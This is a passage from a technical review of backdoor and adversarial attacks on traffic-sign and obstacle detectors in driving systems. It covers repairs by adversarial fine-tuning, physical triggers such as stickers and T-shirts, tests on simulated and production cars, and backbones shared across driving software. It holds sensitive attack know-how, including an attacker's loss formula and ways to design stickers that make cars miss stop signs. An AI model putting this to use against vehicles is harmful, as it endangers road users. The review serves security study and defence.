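Here s_true is the score of the correct class. The first part of the loss pushes s_true above the threshold, and the second pushes the scores of incorrect classes below it. Without this loss, the hundreds of other predictions in an image can outweigh the correction for a single object.

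The researchers tested the method on Pascal VOC and on MTSD, a traffic-sign dataset from the street-photo service Mapillary. They used 500 clean VOC images and 100 clean sign images, about 5% of each training set. The table shows medians across the tests. The true detection rate is the share of triggered objects still labelled correctly. Its median excludes disappearance attacks because, for those attacks, the rate is always 100% minus the attack success rate.

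| Method | Attack success, signs | True detection rate, signs | Clean mAP after repair, signs (before = 100) | Attack success, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 72.2% | 35.9% | 105 | 94.5% |
| Pruning | 87.0% | 13.2% | 102 | 96.7% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 74.7% | 34.8% | 107 | 94.7% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 65.3% | 42.7% | 93 | 94.8% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 3.7% | 86.1% | 91 | 16.3% |

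Sharpness-aware fine-tuning searches for weights that can change slightly without increasing the error much. Like the other older methods, it left most of the backdoor in place. Adversarial fine-tuning was far more effective on signs, and results were broadly similar on photographs of real objects with physical triggers.

The median of 3.7% combines attacks with very different results. After repair, the median success rate was 1.4% for attacks that make the detector mislabel signs, but 25.1% for attacks that make signs disappear. For disappearing signs, the rate was lower without the additional repair loss, at 13.8%. It was 11.2% with the repair loss and a simpler version of the search, which only tries to increase the classification error. The researchers recommend the version in the table because it did best overall when the developer doesn't know the attacker's aim, but a different choice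 might be better for a car that must not miss a stop sign.

The method also does not address attacks that make a model detect objects that aren't there. These attacks survived ordinary fine-tuning best in Chan and colleagues' experiment, and Liu and colleagues' trigger is of the same type.

### Whether to leave the backbone alone

The researchers compared retraining the whole detector with retraining everything except the backbone. Keeping the backbone fixed lowered attack success substantially for YOLOv5, helped modestly for FCOS, and made little difference for DINO, so they kept it fixed in their main tests. They do not explain the difference, but one possibility is that a few hundred images are too few to retrain a large backbone without harming useful features.

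The advice to leave the backbone unchanged does not apply directly to an inherited backdoor. The attacks in the study poisoned the training of a complete detector, so the backdoor may lie largely in the layers after the backbone. If the backbone itself came from the attacker, leaving it unchanged also preserves the neurons that respond to the trigger.

Training only the head could still work in principle, because the head can learn to ignore a trigger feature if one of the computed pixel changes activates it. But a change of 8 out of 255 is small, while a sticker can turn a dark pixel bright yellow. A neuron that needs a large change to activate may stay inactive during the repair and then activate when a car sees the sticker on the road.

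Even a successful repair of the head would protect only that head, so a developer who uses the same backbone to detect pedestrians or lane markings, or who later trains a new head for another country's signs, would have to repeat the work.

Liu and colleagues found that retraining the later stages removed most of the backdoor's effect. This is the more direct evidence about backbones of doubtful origin, but it covers only one attack on one type of backbone. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor also failed when retraining the student model included a layer before the one that held the backdoor, but Jin and colleagues built an attack that often survived full fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have tried adversarial fine-tuning, with and without retraining the backbone, on a detector whose backdoor came only from its backbone.

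### Costs, and the difficulty of checking the result

Retraining needs clean data, though only a modest amount. With about 50 sign images instead of 100, median attack success after adversarial fine-tuning rose from 3.7% to 15.1%, and with about 25 it was 10.8%. The simpler search was less reliable with little data, and attack success rose from 5.9% with 100 images to 43.3% with 25. Someone also has to draw and label the boxes, and the images must come from a source the attacker has not tampered with.

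Computing time matters less for a repair of this size. On an Nvidia H100, a fast data-centre processor, a batch of eight images took 2.0 seconds with YOLOv5 and 4.9 seconds with DINO. At those speeds, 30 epochs on 100 images would take roughly 12 to 31 minutes. The search for harmful pixel changes makes each step take about ten times as long, which a developer would notice when retraining on hundreds of thousands of images.

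A more serious drawback of adversarial fine-tuning is lost accuracy. It lowered mAP on clean signs by nearly 10% relative to its starting value, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by about 5%. A manufacturer using adversarial fine-tuning would accept less accurate detection on every road to guard against a backdoor that may not exist. Training from scratch avoids inherited weights altogether, but the developer then loses the savings that made a shared backbone attractive.

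Even after retraining, a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate. Chan and colleagues raise this objection to pruning methods that track the success rate as it falls, because these methods assume that the user already has triggered images and knows the attacker's goal. Accuracy on clean images is not a substitute, because in the sign tests ordinary fine-tuning improved clean mAP while the attack still worked on most triggered signs.

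Testing the detector on newly computed pixel changes shows whether it resists those changes, but the real trigger may act through other neurons. A low attack success rate can also rise after further fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues' attack hides the backdoor before release and relies on the customer's fine-tuning to restore it.

The published repair results also benefited from knowledge of the real trigger, which a developer would not have. The researchers used the trigger to measure attack success at several limits, then chose 8 out of 255. In FCOS and YOLOv5, smaller limits removed little of the backdoor, and a limit of 32 worked less well than 8.

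## Tests with physical triggers on camera

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers pasted the trigger into image files. On the road, the trigger is a real object, and the camera films it from changing distances and angles. Researchers who filmed real triggers found that they can activate backdoors, though usually less reliably than pasted ones. In each of these tests, as in Gu and colleagues' test with a photograph of a Post-it note on a stop sign, the attacker had planted the backdoor in the detector itself. No published study appears to have tested an inherited backdoor on real traffic signs.

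### How a sticker looks to the camera

An object's width in the image is w = f·W/Z, where W is its real width, Z its distance from the camera and f the focal length in pixels. A 6 mm lens over a sensor with 3-micrometre pixels has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, which gives a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels a horizontal field of view of about 51 degrees. The table applies the formula to a 7.6 cm Post-it note on a 75 cm wide stop sign. The last column accounts for Faster R-CNN rescaling the frame to a height of 600 pixels.

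| Distance | Sign, full frame | Sticker, full frame | Sticker after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 3.0 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 15.2 pixels | 8.4 pixels |

At 50 m, the rescaled sign is about as wide as one cell of the feature map, and the sticker covers about 1% of that cell.

Motion blur is worst at close range. If the sign stands 4 m to the side of the camera's path and the car drives at 50 km/h, its image moves sideways at about 44 pixels per second when the car is 50 m away and 1,100 when it is 10 m away. At dusk, a camera might need an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which smears the sticker by less than half a pixel at 50 m but by 11 pixels at 10 m, most of the sticker's width in the image. In daylight, with an exposure ten times shorter, the blur at 10 m is about one pixel.

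Other conditions change the sticker's appearance too. Turning the sign 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width. Printers and materials shift colours, and dirt or a branch can cover part of the pattern. At night, a road sign reflects headlights back towards the car but plain paper does not, so a yellow note may look like a dark square.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers for classifiers. Abbasi and colleagues conclude from such studies that real objects can be highly effective triggers, but that their effectiveness depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality. *Detector Collapse* (2024) counted successful attacks on object detectors in 100 frames and found that fixed-pattern triggers also became much less effective as distance or angle changed.

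Attackers can prepare a trigger for real-world conditions by varying it during training. *Detector Collapse* used an image generator to produce slightly different versions of its trigger, then activated the backdoor with a real basketball. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) scaled the trigger with the object's size and trained the detector on simulated physical disturbances.

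### Position, size and viewing angle in DETOUR

*DETOUR* (April 2026) varies the trigger's size, position and viewing angle together. The attacker trains the whole detector, a DETR model that passes the backbone's features through a transformer. The backbone starts from clean ImageNet weights, so the backdoor comes from training the detector rather than from the pretrained backbone.

In a preliminary test, the attack worked less well when the trigger's size differed from the one used in training. The researchers trained a detector with a patch 50 pixels wide in the top left corner of images 640 pixels wide. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at that size, about 70% when they enlarged the patch to 100 pixels, and less than 10% when they shrank it to 10. The researchers suggest that a very small trigger gets lost as the network reduces the image's resolution.

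The trigger's position mattered even more. In an attack that relabels every object as "person", a fixed patch succeeded 85% of the time in the corner used for training but averaged only 4% over positions across the image. For the full attack, the researchers photographed a mug from several sides and pasted the pictures into training images at random sizes and positions. This attack averaged 83% over all positions. The comparison mainly shows the value of varied training, because the fixed patch had appeared in only one place during training.

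The mug did not have to touch the object it affected. Unlike Faster R-CNN's region pooling, DETR's transformer relates all parts of the image to one another, which may let a trigger elsewhere in the scene change how DETR detects the sign.

*DETOUR* argues that a visible everyday object works better with printing and real cameras than a faint pattern, because changes in lighting, ink or material can make the pattern fade. But its experiments insert the mug digitally, so this claim remains untested. The trigger sizes it evaluates are also large for a road scene. If the camera in the worked example shrinks its frame to 640 pixels wide, an 8 cm mug must be about 1.1 m away to appear 50 pixels wide. At 20 m, an object would have to be 1.5 m wide to look as large.

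### A T-shirt filmed in 17 videos

Ma and colleagues used a real blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which cost about $3.50, as the trigger in both training and testing. They filmed three volunteers and drew boxes around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. They used about 500 of these images, roughly 3% of the training set, to train the detectors to ignore anyone wearing the shirt.

The researchers then filmed 17 test videos with an iPhone, with different people wearing the shirt. They counted the attack as successful in a frame if no predicted box overlapped the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5. They excluded one video in which people walked away from the camera and the bear was out of sight. The table shows average success per frame; the averages for Faster R-CNN are calculated from the paper's results for individual videos.

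| Scene | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors (3 videos) | 1–2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% | 89.2% |
| Corridor (1) | Up to 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% | 98.7% |
| Moving camera (1) | Up to 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Outdoors (5) | Up to 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Car park entrance (3) | Up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
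| Basketball court (3) | 1–10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 88.5% |

The detors still found people wearing the same shirt in other colours, so the shirt's design alone did not hide them. In two extra clips from a crowded canteen, where the bystanders did not know about the experiment, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet missed the person in the trigger shirt in every frame.

These results depended on 50 extra training images taken in poor light or at long distance. Without them, YOLOv3's average fell from 97.9% to 85.9%, and its result in one basketball video fell from 100% to 58.2%.

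Poisoned data alone was also not enough for Faster R-CNN, giving an average success rate of only 14.3%. Ma and colleagues explain that its region proposal network trains on a random sample of background regions, which seldom includes the person in the blue shirt. They therefore made the network treat the wearer as background more often. They also trained the backbone to give nearly the same features for the wearer as for a grey block in the same place. With both changes, the average rose to 94.0%.

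Like the latent backdoor, the grey-block method ties the trigger to chosen features inside the backbone. If a developer froze such a backbone and added a new head, that head might also fail to detect the wearer, because it would receive features that look like an empty grey area. Ma and colleagues did not test this; they trained the backbone and the rest of the detector together.

The videos differ from a drive past a traffic sign in two important ways. A T-shirt covers much of a person, while a Post-it note covers about 1% of a stop sign. The camera moved in only one video, circling a person about a metre away. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) describes a dataset of about the same size, roughly 11,800 frames with T-shirts and hats as triggers, so it may use the same footage.

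### How retraining affected the T-shirt at a distance

Of these studies, Ma and colleagues' transfer test comes closest to filming an inherited backdoor. A user downloads the backdoored CenterNet detector and adds two classes, elephants and stop signs. The user trains it for 50 epochs with the reusable layers frozen, then trains all layers for another 50. The user therefore inherits a complete detector, and the videos still test whether it misses people.

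The average success rate fell to 78.5%. It stayed at 100% in the four videos filmed within 2 m, but in the twelve with maximum distances of 5 to 10 m, it fell from an average of about 99% to 71%. In one of those twelve, filmed outdoors, it fell to 53%. The videos also differ in lighting and movement, so distance may not be the only cause. Still, the results suggest that after retraining weakens a backdoor, the trigger may have to appear larger or clearer to activate it. A sticker on a traffic sign would then work over a shorter stretch of road.

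### Real traffic signs

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, tested physical triggers on traffic signs. In their demonstration videos, the trigger makes a detector read give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs. In others, the detector misses stop, keep-left and T-junction signs.

According to *BadDet+*, Doan and colleagues found that attacks trained with digital triggers carried over poorly to real signs, so they added pictures of physical triggers to the training images. Their attack, Morph, plants the backdoor during the detector's own training.

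For *BadDet+* (2026), researchers digitally pasted a blue square onto signs in the Mapillary dataset to train and test detectors, then tested the detectors on Doan and colleagues' images of real signs with physical triggers. The pasted square measured 10% of the sign's shorter side, about the proportion of a Post-it note on a stop sign. The researchers left out triggers smaller than 4 pixels, which would exclude stop signs more than about 38 m from the camera in the worked example.

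The attacker controls the detector's training and adds a penalty whenever a box on a triggered sign keeps the correct label:

P = −log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

z is the score for the correct class, τ is a threshold, and σ converts the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.05 when z is 3 below the threshold and 3.05 when it is 3 above. Training therefore lowers z, and the detector reports the attacker's label or no sign.

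The table gives averages for triggers placed high on the sign, low on it, or in both places. The researchers counted each sign in each image separately.

| Detector | Wrong label appears, digital | Wrong label appears, physical | Correct label remains, physical | Sign missed, digital | Sign missed, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 96.4% | 85.2% | 44.4% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.8% | 89.8% | 26.8% | 94.9% | 62.0% |
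| DINO | 95.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 92.0% | 67.7% | 30.9% | 93.0% | 65.6% |

The attack succeeded less often on every detector when the triggers were physical, with drops of 8 to 34 percentage points. The physical images also show different signs and surroundings, so the trigger may not account for the whole drop.

Some signs would have gone undetected even without a backdoor. The results do not include a clean detector's miss rate on the physical signs, but the failed attacks give a rough idea of it. After one failed attack, Faster R-CNN missed only 0.5% of the physical signs, so ordinary misses probably explain almost none of its 62% miss rate. FCOS missed at least 12.5% after every attack, so ordinary misses could explain more of its miss rate.

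With the older *BadDet* attack, Faster R-CNN assigned the attacker's label to 94.1% of the physical signs but still assigned the correct label to 99.0%, so at least 93% of the signs received both labels.

An attacker who leaves a sticker on a sign also cannot choose which cars it affects. *FIGhost* points out that physical triggers such as stickers and traffic cones act on every target once they are in place. Some researchers have instead tried laser spots, which an attacker can switch on from a distance.

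### A comparison with lane detection

Physical triggers also lost some of their effect in lane detection. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, poisoned 10% of a lane detector's training images so that a traffic cone or a patch of mud would make it report the lane lines 60 pixels to one side. The backdoor was again in the detector itself.

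Researchers photographed real cones on closed roads, by day and by night. Across 100 photographs, the attack had a success rate of 57%. This is the share of points along the lane lines that landed within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them, not the share of photographs in which the attack worked.

The corresponding digital result was 74.19%, but that test used a mud trigger on a public dataset, so the 17-point difference can't be attributed to the use of a real object alone. When Liao and colleagues added simulated disturbances to the cone photographs, the success rate fell to 45% with rain, 48% with blur and 49% with partial occlusion. These drops, which they call slight, are between 14% and 21% of the original rate.

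### Single frames and a whole approach

A car's response to a sign depends on how its software combines camera frames with each other and with maps and other sensors. None of these studies appears to report how often a trigger changes the car's reading of a sign over the car's whole approach to it.

In Ma and colleagues' videos, average success per frame fell by about a fifth after retraining, but the number of videos in which CenterNet missed the wearer in every counted frame fell by two-thirds, from 12 of 16 to four. Those four were all filmed within 2 m. The count evidently leaves out frames in which the bear was hidden, since the paper notes that the detectors did find the wearer when the bear was out of view.

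The order of the failures matters too. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes 2.9 seconds to go from 50 m to 10 m before a sign, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 86 frames in that time. If a sticker works only within 25 m, the detector reads the sign correctly in the first 54 frames and wrongly in the last 32, so the attack succeeds in 37% of frames. The car would end up with the wrong sign if its software used the latest reading, but not if it kept the first stable one. If the same 32 errors were scattered over the approach, a majority vote over short runs of frames would remove most of them.

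## Evidence from driving systems in use

A wrong label from the detector does not always cause a wrong manoeuvre. Later software may discard the error or keep it, and in most cars a driver can still step in. Researchers have measured the effect of these later stages in simulators and production cars, but they used adversarial examples, so their results apply only partly to backdoors.

### From a label to a manoeuvre

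In a system built from separate stages, the detector passes its boxes and labels to a tracker, which links detections of the same sign across frames. The tracker starts a record after the detector finds the sign in several consecutive frames and deletes the record after several consecutive misses. A planner uses the record to decide whether to stop or change speed, and a controller works the brakes and accelerator.

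*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists tracker settings from existing software. Baidu's Apollo needs four detections to start a record and six misses to delete it. Autoware, an open-source system, needs three detections and five misses. A tracker from a research paper deletes a record only after 40 misses.

These settings matter a great deal. If a sticker hides a stop sign in 90% of frames, independently in each frame, the chance that the system misses the sign in six given frames in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For 40 frames, it is 1.5%. Real errors tend to cluster because a sign looks much the same from one frame to the next, so long runs of misses are probably more common than this.

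Other sources can expose a camera's error. A map may record a stop sign that the camera misses. Radar and lidar, which measure distances with radio waves and laser light, can detect a car crossing the junction, but they cannot read the number on a speed limit sign. It is unclear how many cars check signs against other sources. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, looked at the 15 best-selling car brands in the US and found camera-based sign recognition in at least 13. For 12 of those, the websites and manuals mentioned only the camera. Manuals leave out many technical details, so this doesn't rule out the use of maps.

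### Who could catch the error

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation. Each level applies to a driving feature while it is switched on, so the same car can operate at different levels on one trip.

| SAE level | What the system does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver |
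| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions, and asks the driver to take over when necessary | System, until the driver takes over |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions and needs no driver to take over | System |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | System |

A speed-limit warning is a level 0 function. If it misreads a sign, the dashboard shows the wrong limit, and the car may warn a driver who is not speeding or fail to warn one who is. The driver can still read the sign and still controls the speed. The main danger is that a driver who missed the sign relies on the display.

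EU rules have required a more active version, intelligent speed assistance, in all new cars since July 2024. It alerts drivers who exceed the limit, for example with a sound or by pushing back against the accelerator. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 allows the system to get the limit from road signs, map data or both. Drivers must be able to exceed the indicated speed and to switch the system off, though it comes back on the next time they start the car. The regulation also calls for performance targets that keep errors in real driving low. A wrong reading can annoy or mislead drivers, but they can override the system.

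The driver has less time to catch a misread sign when an assistance system sets the speed itself. In the demonstration by Doan and colleagues, a trigger made a detector classify 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h. A car that responded by accelerating at 1 metre per second squared would take about eight seconds to reach the higher speed, enough time for an attentive driver to brake. Radar would keep the car from running into slower traffic ahead, but on an empty road only the driver or a map could catch the error.

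A driverless car has no driver to notice a stop sign that its camera misses. If the car's map includes the sign, the planner can still stop the car. But a temporary sign at roadworks may not be on the map, so the car could enter the junction without stopping. Whether it avoids a collision would then depend on how early its sensors detect crossing traffic. A remote operator is unlikely to react within the few seconds available.

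### Missed stop signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether stickers that hide stop signs from a detector also make a car drive past them. They printed stop signs with stickers from earlier attacks, placed them at the roadside and filmed them along the direction of travel, from 45 m to 4 m away. They measured how often four detectors found the signs in each distance band. In a driving simulator, they deleted stop-sign detections at random to match those rates. The simulated car had a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller of the type used in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

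None of the existing attacks made the car cross the stop line, although the most effective one succeeded in 71.2% of frames. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop, and the detector usually found the sign before the car got that close. Between 15 and 20 m from the sign, one of the attacked detectors found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker never lost it.

The frame-level rates also overstate the attacks' effect, because they include frames where the detector would have missed the sign anyway. The 71.2% rate comes from YOLOv2, an old detector that never found a clean stop sign beyond 20 m. Averaged over the same distance bands, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the sticker added only about five percentage points. YOLOv5 missed the clean sign 26.0% of the time and the altered one 41.0%. It found every clean sign within 20 m, but only 52.3% at 30 to 35 m and none beyond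 40 m.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed stickers for the whole driving system. They concentrated on the stretch of road between where the sign is first detected and the last point where the car can still stop. Earlier attacks had given all sign sizes equal weight when computing the sticker, but they changed the mix to reflect how often each size appears. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames in which the sign has width s is proportional to 1/s². A camera therefore records 25 times as many frames with a sign about 20 pixels wide as with one about 100 pixels wide.

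| Detector | Frame-level success, old sticker | Frame-level success, new sticker | Runs past the stop line with the new sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

With the old stickers, the car stopped in every run under these conditions. The table omits speeds at which the car did not stop reliably even at a clean sign. The 10% result for YOLOv5 required a further change to the sticker. An increase of 17 to 21 points in frame-level success was enough to raise violations from zero to about 70% on average, because the new stickers worked where the system determined whether the car would stop.

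The result for the old stickers also depends on how hard the car brakes. The distance needed to stop from speed v at deceleration a is v²/2a. At 35 mph, this is about 20 m for hard braking at 6.0 metres per second squared and 36 m for gentler braking at 3.4. In a separate test with YOLOv5 at that speed, an old sticker caused no violations when the car braked hard. With gentle braking, the car crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. A car designed for comfortable stops needs to recognise the sign from farther away, where it looks small and is hard to detect.

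Deleting detections independently in each frame probably understated the effect of the old stickers, because it breaks up the long runs of misses that cause a tracker to drop a sign.

### Four production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, published in 2019, describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system in a real car. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a larger test, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used or which car gave which result.

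The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide signs from detectors. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each sticker using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping it would also work on the cars. They drove each car past the signs three times per sticker, at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign is before the car passes it. The cars displayed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign.

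| Car | Sign | Clean sign displayed | Stickers that hid the sign | Remembered the sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research detectors. Both successful stickers hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, so an attack that fails on most cars can still be reliable on one.

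The cars displayed the clean signs in all 15 runs. Fifteen runs are too few to establish a low error rate, since a system that fails 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 15. The tests also took place in good light with no other traffic.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes every car the five brands sold, although the researchers tested one model from each of four of those brands. Other models from the same brand may have different cameras and software.

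### The effect of remembering signs

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, because they kept its type and location in memory until they passed that location.

A car with this kind of memory needs to detect a sign only once. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed at every opportunity, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the detector can see a clean sign from distance d, the car travels at speed v, and storing the sign takes time t. The car then has about d/(vt) opportunities. If the attack succeeds at each one with probability p, its overall success rates are:

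Hidden sign: p^(d/vt)

False sign: 1 − (1 − p)^(d/vt)

Wang, Xie and colleagues use a version in which p varies with distance. At 30 mph, a detection distance of 30 m and a storage time of half a second give about 4.5 opportunities.

| Success at each opportunity | Sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% | 80% |
| 60% | 10% | 98% |
| 90% | 62% | Over 99.9% |

The researchers applied their formula to the three hiding attacks on research detectors, using stickers computed for those detectors. Average success fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

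They suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on production cars. Their results only partly fit this, because all six stickers failed on Car 1, which did not keep stop signs in memory, while the two successful stickers worked on a car that did. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that stickers computed using public detectors don't work on the manufacturers' networks.

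The slow test speed also made the attack harder. At 5 mph, the car in the example would have about 27 opportunities to detect the sign instead of 4.5. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time at each opportunity, the chance of keeping the sign hidden throughout falls from 62% to 6%. The same stickers might therefore work better at normal speeds.

### False signs

Later results support the prediction that making a detector see a false sign is easier than hiding a real one from it. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that detectors identify as traffic signs. They tested the posters on two production cars, one with a false 5 km/h limit and the other with a false "children crossing" sign. They drove past each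 poster ten times, clearing the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs overall.

In a simulator, a poster that the detector read as a stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while posters from earlier attacks never did. The researchers attribute the difference to how far away detectors could recognise the posters. They recognised the new poster from up to 30 m away, but one of the older ones from only about 15 m, which left the car too little time to respond.

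The production cars only displayed the false signs to the driver, so the test does not show that either car would have braked. If a car with level 2 or higher driving automation acted on a false 5 km/h limit on a fast road, it could cause a rear-end collision.

### What carries over to backdoors

Trackers, memory, maps and braking distances affect a wrong detection in the same way whether it comes from an adversarial example or a backdoor. The success rates do not carry over, because the two attacks depend on different conditions. An adversarial sticker has to exploit a weakness that the manufacturer's network shares with a public one. A backdoor trigger does not depend on a shared weakness, but it works only if the manufacturer built its detector on the poisoned backbone and the backdoor survived retraining. The 6.67% success rate on production cars is therefore neither an upper nor a lower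 limit for a backdoor.

The distance at which a trigger works may matter more than its average success rate. Physical triggers generally need to appear large enough in the image, which happens late in the approach. For example, a car might travel at 50 km/h with a camera that records 20 frames per second, and meet a trigger that hides a stop sign only within 25 m. A tracker that deletes a sign after six missed detections would drop this one at about 21 m. If the planner is set to brake hard at the last possible moment, 16 m before the line, the sign is already gone by then and the car drives on. The car would still stop if the tracker deleted the sign only after 40 misses, which takes about 28 m of travel, or kept it until the car passed it.

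When the detector mislabels a sign, the outcome also depends on whether the car keeps its first reading of the sign or its latest. Neither of the two hiding studies tested this.

A car's memory most helps backdoors that make a detector report objects that aren't there, because a single false detection may be enough. In Chan and colleagues' experiment with complete detectors, these backdoors also survived clean fine-tuning better than other types. False signs may therefore be a more realistic outcome than missed ones, although most traffic-sign demonstrations have focused on missed or mislabelled signs.

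### Shared backbones in driving software

An inherited backdoor can reach a car only if the car's software reuses a network from another source. Commercial sign-recognition systems are closed, so outsiders usually cannot tell which backbone they contain or how the manufacturer trained it. Open-source projects give a partial view.

The clearest example is *SceneSeg*, an Autoware network that marks the pixels belonging to vehicles, people, animals and other obstacles. Its model card lists Google's EfficientNet-B0, a publicly available image classifier, as the base model. SceneSeg is part of Vision Pilot, a software package that, according to the Autoware Foundation's *CES Community Demo #2* (2025), is meant to provide production-ready level 2 driver assistance for car manufacturers and their suppliers.

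This shows that developers of software meant for production cars start from public backbones, but SceneSeg is not a sign detector. The Autoware Foundation's *software configuration* page lists six networks in this family, for tasks such as finding lanes, roadworks and drivable road, but none for reading signs. A backdoor inherited by SceneSeg would be more likely to affect obstacle detection. The model card also doesn't specify whether the developers froze EfficientNet's weights or retrained them.

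openpilot is already in use on roads as a level 2 system, and its developer, comma.ai, publishes the model. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted a version called Cinque to follow routes and make turns. Its image encoder, the part that serves as the backbone, has 352.9 million parameters, more than 90% of the model. The researchers froze it and trained only the layers that plan the car's path, along with some new inputs. The final training run took about one hour on a single graphics card, and the resulting model came third in a simulated driving competition run by Nvidia.

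Gao and colleagues chose to freeze the encoder, and comma.ai may train its own releases differently. The encoder was also trained on driving data, not on a general image collection such as ImageNet. Still, the project shows how easily a third party can build a driving system on someone else's frozen encoder. Any backdoor in that encoder would have passed into the new system unchanged.

Some systems share a backbone among several tasks, so a poisoned backbone could affect all of them. *NVAutoNet* (2024), for example, combines features from cameras around the car into a single view from above and passes it to several perception heads.

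### End-to-end and vision-language models

Many newer driving models have no separate sign detector. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as combining camera images with the car's speed and navigation instructions to predict a series of points for the car to follow. A controller turns the points into steering and acceleration. Some also include a language model that can answer questions about the scene or explain a decision.

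The new designs still borrow image encoders. According to Gao and colleagues, most recent approaches attach a driving head to a general-purpose vision backbone. Examples from the past few years differ in where the encoder comes from and what happens to it afterwards:

- *LMDrive* (2023) first trained its encoder to detect objects, read traffic lights and predict the car's path. The developers then discarded those heads and froze the encoder for use with a language model.
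- FastDrive, a vision-language model described in *Structured Labeling Enables Faster Vision-Language Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), uses the public encoder InternViT-300M, which its makers had trained to imitate a much larger network. The encoder accounts for about a third of FastDrive's 0.9 billion parameters.
- Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, built a driving model on pre-trained vision transformers at valeo.ai, the research laboratory of the car-parts supplier Valeo.
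- *FROST-Drive* (2026) keeps its vision encoder frozen.

These are research models, so they show where development is heading, not what carmakers have installed. Robotics has a similar practice. Zeng and She (2026), in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, note that models for controlling robot arms typically reuse the image encoder of an earlier vision-language model, and that developers seldom publish comparisons with other encoders. An encoder can therefore pass through several organisations before it reaches a robot or a car.

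In an end-to-end model, the trigger for an inherited backdoor would alter the features from which the model predicts the car's path. The model may not produce a "stop" label at all, so other software would have nothing to compare with a map. A sticker could make the car slow down, drift or drive on, and a developer who measured only sign-reading accuracy would not notice.

Sun and colleagues show that a visual pattern can influence such a model without a sign. They put a screen on the back of a car driving ahead of the victim's car and changed the pattern as the victim's car reacted. In simulation, they diverted the victim to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 routes. They used an adversarial attack on clean models, so their results do not show how well a backdoor would survive in this kind of model.

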